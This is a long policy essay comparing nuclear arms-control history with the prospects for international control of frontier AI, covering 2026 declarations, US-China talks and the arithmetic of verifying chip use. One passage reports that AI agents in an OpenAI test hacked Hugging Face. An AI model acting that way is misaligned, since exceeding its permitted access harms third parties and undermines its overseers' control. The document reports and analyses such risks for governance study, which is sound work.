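The first attempt was the most ambitious. In January 1946 the UN General Assembly's first resolution set up a commission to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons and keeping atomic energy peaceful. A group of American advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, considered relying on inspectors but rejected the idea. Inspectors would have to catch small diversions from large lawful flows if states could legally run their own enrichment plants. The advisers instead proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and operate every dangerous plant itself. Any national enrichment plant would then be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what it was for. The MIRI draft treaty similarly presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence.

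Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan in June 1946, made it stricter. Violators would face swift punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. Baruch's order would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the only bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some.

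Moscow had other reasons to refuse. It expected American allies to hold a majority in the new authority, and it relied on its veto for protection at the UN. It also did not want foreign managers and inspectors in its closed society. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945, and many historians doubt that any offer would have made him give it up. It did not help that the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, in the middle of the talks. At the end of the year the commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Moscow the vote had no effect, and the first Soviet bomb exploded in August 1949.

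Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied these years for lessons about other dangerous technologies. They found that fear can win broad support for radical schemes, but that this support may be shallow or cynical. Secrecy played a large and perhaps harmful part, and technical experts mattered most when they were also politically skilled. Policymaking looked more like improvisation than grand strategy. These findings count against the simple view that shared fear produces agreement. In 1946 the fear was intense and public, and one side made a far-reaching offer, but each government feared the other more than it feared the bomb.

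### What fear needed before it produced treaties

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the best evidence that fear can change policy. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war at between one in three and even. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link between their capitals. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Soviet Union had rejected much the same partial ban when the United States and Britain offered it in August 1962, two months before the crisis.

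The treaty depended on other conditions as well. Aircraft could collect the radioactive debris of an atmospheric test far from the site, so neither side had to admit inspectors. Both countries also gave up little, because they went on testing underground, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. Khrushchev was also falling out with China, which wanted its own bomb and denounced the treaty. But fear also led the Soviet Union to build more weapons. Its leaders concluded that they had backed down over Cuba because they were weaker, and by 1968 their arsenal had nearly tripled.

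The NPT took five more years. Ireland had campaigned for such a treaty since 1958, and the General Assembly endorsed the idea unanimously in 1961, but the superpowers were divided over West Germany. The United States was planning a NATO fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several countries, including West Germany, and Moscow would not sign a treaty that allowed it. China's first test, in October 1964, gave both governments more reason to worry about the spread of the bomb, and Washington eventually dropped the fleet. In August 1967 the two submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank because they had not yet agreed on it. States without the bomb then bargained for access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks.

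The superpowers accepted the NPT partly because it restricted other countries' arsenals and left their own alone. The Baruch Plan had offered them no such common interest against third parties.

A rough condition summarises this history. A government gains from an agreement if

p × C > q × L + G

where p is the amount by which the agreement lowers the chance of catastrophe, C is the harm a catastrophe would do, q is the chance that a rival cheats undetected, L is the harm of falling behind that rival, and G is the value of whatever the government gives up. Fear of the technology raises the left side, and fear of the rival raises the right. In 1963 q was close to zero and G was small. In 1946 both sides thought q was high, and Moscow would have given up its whole bomb programme.

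The condition also shows how much verification matters to frightened leaders. Suppose they consider a catastrophe 20 times as bad as falling behind, and believe an agreement would make it one percentage point less likely. Even if they gave up nothing, they would gain only if the chance of undetected cheating were below 20 per cent. No inspection system will persuade leaders who think the danger is imaginary, because they put p at zero.

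For AI, "shared fear" can mean the fear executives express, the fear of governments whose countries have no frontier developer, Washington's and Beijing's fear of AI itself, or their fear of each other. The evidence differs for each.

### The fear of executives

In May 2023, Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the three leading developers (Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety. Its single 22-word sentence said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but it was easy to sign because it committed nobody to anything.

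By September 2026 the warnings had become more specific, partly because of an accident that summer, when AI agents in an OpenAI test hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) reports that a UN-backed scientific panel responded by warning that current safeguards were "unravelling". Two days later, on 23 September, Altman and Amodei addressed the UN Security Council. "We could lose control of the future to AI," Altman said, according to *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not help build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing and for preventing misuse and loss of control.

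Amodei has set out the fullest version of this view in two essays. *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposes three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators with access like that of employees. Democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI. The United States would seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for American legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems building their own successors without people), and pacing of the frontier as a whole.

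He opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think they could not. The MIRI researchers share his concern about loss of control but not his confidence that careful companies can manage it. The executives' fear therefore supports slower development and outside checks, which is much less than the draft treaty demands.

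Critics reply that the companies giving these warnings are also racing. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if necessary. Amodei defends Anthropic's position as a "Race to the Top", in which a leading developer's good practices spread to its competitors, but he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, answers that Anthropic's lead pushes others towards superintelligence too, and that by Amodei's own account the method still works from second place, though less powerfully. He considers Anthropic's standards "still woefully inadequate", and says that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it in the short term and sometimes doesn't.

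Companies may sincerely fear catastrophe and still race. A company that stops alone lowers the chance of catastrophe only slightly if its rivals carry on, and it alone bears the losses from stopping. The same reasoning kept frightened governments building bombs. Executives also have commercial reasons to prefer rules that apply to everyone, since such rules preserve the lead of whoever is ahead when they take effect. So far the companies have mainly accepted measures that barely slow them down, such as admitting evaluators. Their testimony is good evidence that informed people consider the danger real, but weaker evidence that fear will produce restraint.

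### The fear of states without frontier developers

On 21 September 2026, the day of the scientific panel's warning, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an initiative led by Finland and Norway. They represented 20 countries and the European Commission, and included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of Kenya and South Africa. The text says that AI must remain under human control. It asks companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, and asks governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise. It also says UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

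This comes closest to an official request for an "IAEA for AI", though the text uses the verb "explore" and does not mention inspections or penalties. None of the Security Council's five permanent members signed at launch, and none of the twelve leading developers counted earlier is headquartered in a country that did. Britain and France were still sympathetic. At the Security Council, the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI controls at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom.

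France then gathered governments and companies in Paris on 9 November. The resulting *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) commits its signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format, and they accept safety standards set by national authorities with independent evaluators. The signatories are six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral.

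The list of absentees matters more. Neither the United States nor China signed, nor did Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI or any Chinese company. Anthropic and OpenAI were the only signatories among the twelve leading developers. Of the 20 countries behind the September call, only five signed in Paris. The declaration remains open to others.

These governments have little to lose from limits on frontier AI, since their own companies are not building it, so their G in the condition above is small. They resemble Ireland, which in 1958 started the campaign for a non-proliferation treaty that only the superpowers could deliver. They also want access to the technology, which was part of the NPT bargain too. The September call warns against widening the gap between countries in access to AI, and its signatories would probably resist a system that kept the technology for the states that already have it.

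Countries other than the United States and China do have some leverage. The Netherlands signed both texts, and it decides where ASML may sell its machines. The European Union can set conditions for selling models in its market. Aguirre, who heads the campaign group Future of Life Institute, wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, license developers, and make executives criminally liable for serious harm. A large group of countries could adopt these rules without American or Chinese consent, but they have not done so, and the two texts leave penalties to others or omit them.

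### Washington's and Beijing's fear of AI

The American government expresses little fear of AI itself. On 22 September President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure". A week later Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

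Chinese leaders talk about the danger more readily. During his visit to Washington in September, President Xi said that AI must develop under human control. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). But China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, used the Security Council meeting mainly to warn against blocs. He accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony" and asked countries to promote open-source models. Promoting these models would make catastrophe more likely if it could come from a copied model. Beijing has also accepted no limit on its own developers.

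The United States and China have nevertheless agreed to talk about AI. They held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, then let the subject drop. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that they decided at a Beijing summit in May 2026 to resume the talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that officials held a first session in September as part of their trade negotiations. Later that month, at the Washington summit, Trump and Xi agreed to continue the dialogue and create a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

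The published versions differ slightly, but neither limits what anyone may build. The White House text, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November". The Chinese text calls it the AI dialogue and puts the exchange "in November".

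| Date in 2026 | Text or meeting | Main content | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 September | Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Testing, common standards, study of an international institution | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| 25 September | Washington summit | Dialogue on AI risks and benefits, incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| 29 September | White House accord | Voluntary audits, internal controls and board oversight | Signed with six companies | Not a party |
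| 9 November | Paris declaration | Common framework for evaluating models | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| 19 November | Shenzhen meeting | Humans involved in major military decisions | Agreed | Agreed, by the American account |

The incident channel is the most practical result, and its closest nuclear precedent is the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, rather than the 1963 hotline. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for almost three days. States negotiated the convention within five months of the accident. It requires a government to report the time, place and nature of any nuclear accident that may spread radiation across borders. No equivalent requirements have been published for the AI channel. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear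 which incidents would count and what each side would tell the other. By mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Officials on both sides understood the gap. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that time had been short in September and that specific issues would wait for November. It proposes that the two countries first define a "major risk" and a serious loss of control, then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if one side fails to report. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to compare methods of testing advanced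 models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

It is uncertain whether the November round took place. On 8 October, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman was asked when it would be held and referred the question to other officials, 华尔街见闻 reported. On 24 November a commentary by Gilad Abiri in the Chinese magazine Caixin still listed it as due that month.

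Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned against regulation that could hold back innovation, while Xi again called for human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same day, he said of strong regulation, "Frankly, I won't allow that."

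The clearest outcome was an agreement that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Bessent said the two presidents had reached it, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. It extends a November 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that nine days after the Shenzhen meeting, neither side had explained how the new agreement would work. Nobody has proposed a way to verify it, and verification would be hard because the difference between a system that recommends a strike and one that orders it may be a single line of code.

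Neither government gives up much by promising to keep humans in command, since no general wants to lose control of his own forces. The promise also doesn't cover the civilian models that worry Altman and Amodei most. The two governments have shown that they are willing to talk about accidents and to avoid the most alarming military uses. That is more than they had agreed by the end of 2025, but the optimistic argument requires much more fear than this shows.

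### Their fear of each other

Rivalry affects even the meetings meant to reduce risk. Three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington tightened its chip controls and restricted Chinese access to computing abroad. On his return, Bessent said that American companies must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said hackers were using in cyberattacks. Amodei's plan has the same tension, since it asks the United States to cooperate with China on safety while denying it chips. China could reasonably see the controls as an attempt to make its inferior position permanent, much as Moscow saw the stages of the Baruch Plan.

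The case for AI safety talks is also partly competitive. Chow reports that former American officials value them because they would give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This argument may help win support for the talks in the United States, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little.

Mutual fear can still produce agreements, and in the Cold War it produced most of them. The 1963 hotline required Kennedy and Khrushchev to agree only that neither wanted to start a war by mistake, not to trust each other or dislike nuclear weapons. Bessent described the AI dialogue similarly, as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and said that competition would not affect the agreement on military decisions. On this reasoning, we should expect two frightened rivals to agree first on warning channels and promises about military command.

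Limits on development are harder, because each government believes that the other would gain from its restraint. Soviet and American leaders got around a similar difficulty by limiting the spread of the bomb to other countries before they limited their own arsenals. The United States and China might in theory do the same for AI, since neither would benefit if a terrorist group or a smaller state obtained a model that could design a pathogen. But in 1968 both superpowers wanted other countries to go without the bomb, whereas Beijing now encourages other countries to adopt Chinese open-weight models, and countries that build on them don't depend on American companies.

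## Which premise carries the most weight?

Scholars offer three main explanations for why so few states have nuclear weapons: exporters and inspectors kept the materials and technology out of reach, the superpowers pressed other states to give up their efforts to get them, or most states never wanted the bomb very much. Fear of nuclear war cannot explain the small number by itself, since the two governments that feared it most also built the largest arsenals. The optimistic argument about AI relies heavily on the nuclear record, so it matters which explanation is right.

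### Control of materials and technology

If scarce technology held states back, more of them should have built bombs once the technology became easier to make. We can test this with the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 gathers near the wall, leaving the gas in the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly every state could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or export-controlled imports.

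According to Milan's 2025 blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, which draws on Kemp's article, early enrichment used nearly three times as much electricity as the city of Detroit. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million. Kemp found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment, according to Nextgov's *Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014).

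American officials had early warning of this. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes a declassified report in which a contractor concluded that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, though it would need foreign help to do so quickly.

In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says the technical barrier disappeared during the 1970s and 1980s. States still had to know how to run a research programme, and Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at that. But Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges and never built weapons, so something other than technology must have stopped them.

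The best evidence for supply controls comes from Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019). She finds that trade in civilian nuclear technology contributed, to varying degrees, to the weapons programmes of eight of the ten states that have built the bomb. When many suppliers compete, buyers can play them off against one another and demand looser conditions. Only great powers can restrain the sellers, and they do it best when they are not intense rivals. Seven states acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014, so the rate fell from about 2.3 a decade to 0.4.

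That decline came while centrifuges were getting easier to build, so scarce technology cannot be the main reason for it. In Gheorghe's account, suppliers held back because great powers made them, so her explanation depends partly on political pressure.

### Pressure from the superpowers

Gavin (2015) argues in *Strategies of Inhibition* that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has driven American policy for seven decades, separately from containing communism and opening markets. The United States used treaties, alliances, security guarantees, sanctions and preventive military action, and it applied them to friends as well as enemies.

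*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to explain why a superpower would deny the bomb to its friends. If the United States let its allies have nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union would let its own allies have them too. Neither superpower would gain much on the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed their protection. The United States had already lost influence over France this way, and the Soviet Union over China. Both superpowers therefore did better by enforcing a ban on everyone else.

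Coe and Vaynman found support for the model in archives and in data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or obey the NPT. They conclude that the treaty system substantially reduced the spread of the bomb. But the superpowers were able to coerce the few states that held out only because most others complied voluntarily.

The threat of sanctions works mainly on governments that never start a weapons programme, just as speeding fines work mainly on drivers who slow down and never get a ticket. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann makes this point in a discussion of Nicholas Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). Sanctions succeeded in only three of the 22 cases Miller examined in which a country had already started a programme, but that figure is misleading because it leaves out the governments that were deterred.

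Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested whether the threat of American sanctions deters states from seeking nuclear weapons, using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000. Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made the threat credible. Since then, he found, only insulated, inward-looking regimes have pursued the bomb. States that relied on American trade, aid or troops had too much to lose.

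The timing leaves some doubt about what caused the change. Fuhrmann points out that the NPT took effect only six years before Miller's dividing line of 1976, and another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, notes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group also dates from the mid-1970s. Miller controlled for whether each state had joined the treaty, but the treaty may also have influenced states that stayed out.

Taiwan shows how pressure and inspection can combine. According to *Proliferation Among Friends* (2013), a conference paper, repeated American threats, including threats to abandon the island, did not change Taiwan's determination to acquire nuclear weapons. Intrusive on-site inspections stopped the work, and Taiwan had to accept them because it depended on the United States for its survival.

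Pressure also had limits. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help, so it set aside its objections to the country's nuclear programme. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), doubts that trouble with allies was the main reason the superpowers cooperated. He gives more weight to the Soviet Union's ability to strike American territory, which made both sides want stability, and to Moscow's fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

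### Weak demand

Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, wrote that about thirty countries had the industry and expertise to build the bomb in a crash programme. He compared three models of why some wanted it and most did not.

According to the security model, states seek nuclear weapons when they face a serious threat that they cannot meet any other way. Strong states build their own, while weaker ones can rely on an ally's. South Africa fits this model well. It built six bombs in the 1980s, when Cuban troops were in Angola and it expected no outside help. If Soviet-backed forces attacked, it planned to reveal the weapons and perhaps test one, hoping to shock the United States into intervening. It halted the programme in 1989, as the threat receded.

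The other models look beyond security. In one, scientists, officials or politicians promote the bomb because it serves their interests at home. In the other, leaders seek or renounce it because of what it symbolizes about their country's modernity and identity. Sagan found that each model explained some cases well and others poorly. In a 2025 reply, Farago accepts that domestic politics and norms matter but argues that neither can replace security as an explanation.

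Policies that reduce demand for nuclear weapons in one way may increase it in another. Sagan notes that an American promise to use nuclear weapons to defend allies gives them less reason to build their own, but also undermines the norm that these weapons are illegitimate.

Kemp gives a similar mixture of reasons why most capable states stopped short of building a bomb. Many were content to be able to build one if they ever needed it. Most faced no urgent threat and valued their economic and security ties with countries that opposed proliferation, and many came to see renouncing the bomb as part of being a responsible state.

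Weak demand also explains why the superpowers were able to enforce the rules. Washington and Moscow would have had to coerce three states if one in ten of Sagan's thirty capable states had badly wanted the bomb, and 27 if nine in ten had.

### What each explanation implies for AI

The three causes probably worked together. Few states wanted nuclear weapons, the superpowers could coerce most of those that did, and controls on technology slowed the rest and sometimes exposed them. The evidence is weakest for controls as the main cause. Still, all these studies draw on one history, and nobody can observe the same decades without the NPT or without American alliances.

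If control of materials was nevertheless decisive, the visibility and supply premises matter most for AI, and Kemp's history of the centrifuge is a warning. The centrifuge took about twenty years to become an ordinary technology. By the earlier estimates of algorithmic efficiency, the compute needed for a given level of ability falls a hundredfold in two to seven years. The 370 chips in the earlier example of a 10^24-operation run would cost roughly $12 million at the price the MIRI researchers used, and a large diesel generator could power them. That is close to the cost and power demand of Kemp's secret centrifuge plant.

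The comparison is less discouraging for controls meant only to preserve a lead. Kemp observed that the technology needed for a bomb had stayed the same while states' abilities grew. Frontier AI keeps advancing, so a follower that reaches last year's level is still behind. But if the danger lies in a particular ability, such as designing a pathogen, the level they need is fixed and followers will eventually reach it.

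If superpower pressure was decisive, the optimistic case depends on whether Washington and Beijing will strike a bargain. Like Gheorghe's buyers, a country that dislikes American conditions can turn to another supplier, in this case by using a Chinese open-weight model. American threats will also be less effective against countries that have this alternative, since they are less likely to meet Miller's condition of dependence.

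The motive that Coe and Vaynman describe is also missing so far. The superpowers learned from France and China how an independent nuclear ally could harm their interests, but no leading AI developer is based in an ally of either power. Hatz also cites Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), who argue that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. They think agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance would be.

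Even if that collusion were fully revived, it would give the optimists only part of what they want, because an agreement on frontier AI would also have to limit the two leading countries.

If nuclear governance worked mainly because demand for the bomb was weak, the outlook for AI is poorer, because nearly every government and large company wants capable AI. The bomb earned its owner no money, and after a few hundred warheads, another adds little. Klyman and Piliero say that, unlike nuclear weapons, AI offers advantages that do not plateau and has not yet caused mass deaths. AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to make restraint a norm.

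However, a country can want to use frontier AI without wanting to build it. Many countries run reactors on fuel that others enrich, and many rely on an ally's nuclear weapons. Reliable access to somebody else's models might similarly reduce the demand for national AI projects, which is the idea behind benefit-sharing in Chips for Peace. But on the security model, Britain and France built their own bombs partly because they doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for them. A government that expects Washington or Beijing to cut off its access during a dispute has a similar reason to build its own model.

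### Removing the premises one at a time

We can also compare the premises by assuming that each in turn is false while the other three hold, and asking which of the three main proposals would still work. In the first case, a hundred organisations in twenty countries could build frontier AI. In the second, a frontier model needs only 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the large run used as an example earlier. In the third, a dozen rival countries make advanced chips. In the fourth, neither the US nor the Chinese government takes the danger of catastrophe seriously.

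| False premise | Inspectorate | Non-proliferation bargain | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Works at higher cost. Inspectors check chips, however many companies own them. | Harder. More capable states need a reason to give up. | Harder. More governments must agree and enforce. |
| Visibility | Fails. A few dozen hidden chips are enough. | Mostly fails. Refusing large orders no longer stops anyone. | Fails, unless governments can verify a ban on research. |
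| Supply | Works for large sites. A complete chip registry is harder to build. | Weakened. Members lose their main penalty and need other sanctions. | Possible, if every chip-making country takes part. |
| Fear | Workable, but rivals have little reason to admit inspectors. | Possible, if both powers want to keep others out. | Fails. Neither power would give up so much. |

The optimistic case suffers most if the visibility premise fails. At the speeds assumed earlier, a run of 10^23 operations would occupy about 37 chips for 90 days and draw some 50 kilowatts. For a 95 per cent chance of finding one of those chips among 20 million registered ones, inspectors would need about 1.6 million random checks. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 checks per inspector a year, that would take 1,600 inspectors a year, nearly six times as many as the IAEA had in 2021. A rich enough agency could hire them, but it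 could do nothing about unregistered chips. The million or so chips that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for could support 27,000 such runs at once.

A non-proliferation bargain would work little better, because 37 chips fit in a few crates and many universities own more. Governments could still agree on how states use AI or punish those that misuse it, as some critics of the nuclear comparison recommend, but that would be a different bargain. A halt would depend on stopping the research itself, and Scher is unsure that anyone can verify that research has stopped.

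The absence of fear weakens the case for the bargain less than the case for the halt. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers policed the spread of the bomb largely to keep their influence over other states. A similar selfish motive could support limits on third countries' AI, but the United States and China would both have to want such limits, and China's promotion of its open-weight models suggests that it does not yet. A halt offers the leaders no comparable advantage, because they would be giving up their own lead.

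The nuclear record offers some reassurance if supply spreads to many countries. Centrifuge technology came within reach of most states, but few of them built the bomb. Alliances, aid and trade gave the United States leverage that did not depend on being the only seller. The same leverage could back an AI agreement, though only against countries that need something else from its members.

The test is artificial because the premises are connected. If frontier AI became cheap enough to hide, more organisations could afford to build it, and the developers premise would fail as well. If chips came from a dozen rival countries, some would never enter a registry, and a large secret project would be harder to detect. The table therefore understates the damage from cheap computation and dispersed chip supply. The premises can also fail partially, which is closer to the situation in late 2026.

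### Does the case rest on a bargain and on large compute?

The results above favour the hypothesis that control depends most on a bargain between Washington and Beijing and on AI capability continuing to need a great deal of compute. But the fear premise needs correcting. The superpowers of the 1960s needed a common interest, and fear of the technology was only one possible source of it.

The best argument against the need for a bargain is that one dominant power might control the technology alone. Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland find in *A subtle call to greatness* that the end of the Cold War strengthened non-proliferation, although many expected the opposite. When there were two superpowers, a state that resisted pressure from one could turn to the other, but after the Cold War it no longer had that option. Gheorghe also expects control to work best under a single dominant power. The United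 States already has most of the world's AI computing power, so it might try to set the rules by itself.

For third countries this is a serious possibility. It does not apply to China, which has its own frontier developers and makes some of its own chips. In Miller's theory, sanctions deter states that depend heavily on the United States, so pressure on China would disappoint because its dependence on American technology, though real, is shrinking. American dominance may not last either. Bell et al. (2023) argue that the foundations of American success against proliferation are eroding, and they put material power first among those foundations. Gheorghe expects nuclear weapons to spread faster as the world moves towards several competing great powers.

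The need for large compute probably matters more to AI restraint than the nuclear record suggests. Nuclear restraint survived after centrifuge plants became small, cheap and hard to detect, so by analogy AI restraint could survive cheap training runs. But nuclear restraint survived because few states wanted the bomb enough to defy the superpowers, and there is no sign of similar reluctance about AI. Where demand is strong, governments have to rely more on seeing and limiting what others do, which is harder when training runs are cheap.

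A more technical objection is that developers may be able to reach the frontier with moderate training runs if they have plenty of compute for experiments, as Anthropic's figures suggest. If so, the leaders could be controlled even if final runs needed little compute, because their research would still need large, visible data centres. This is a good reason to restate the hypothesis in terms of total compute, although limits on total compute would do little to stop followers. A halt or slowdown could therefore last longer than a non-proliferation bargain once training runs need little compute.

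### Do few developers and concentrated supply only make control cheaper?

The companion hypothesis is that the other two premises affect the cost of control more than whether control is possible. This fits the arithmetic of inspection, because the chance that a random check finds a forbidden run is the same whether ten companies own the chips or a thousand. It also fits Kemp's history, in which technology spread widely and restraint held.

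The strongest reply is that the difficulty of enforcement can decide whether control happens at all. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the superpowers enforced the ban because they had few states to coerce, and they would presumably have given up if they had faced dozens. The number of governments matters more here than the number of companies. Two governments have one relationship to settle, but ten have 45, and distrust in any of them may block an agreement. All the leading developers now answer to Washington or Beijing, so a bargain between those two governments could be enough. Ten new companies in California would hardly change that, but a leading developer in each of ten new countries would.

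Besides saving money, concentrated supply makes it feasible to register every new chip. Inspectors would have to be able to watch every factory that makes them, which is practical while one Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced processors. Supply doesn't have to stay this concentrated forever, because new chip makers could join the same registry. But it has to stay concentrated long enough for governments to set one up, so the hypothesis is only half right on this point.
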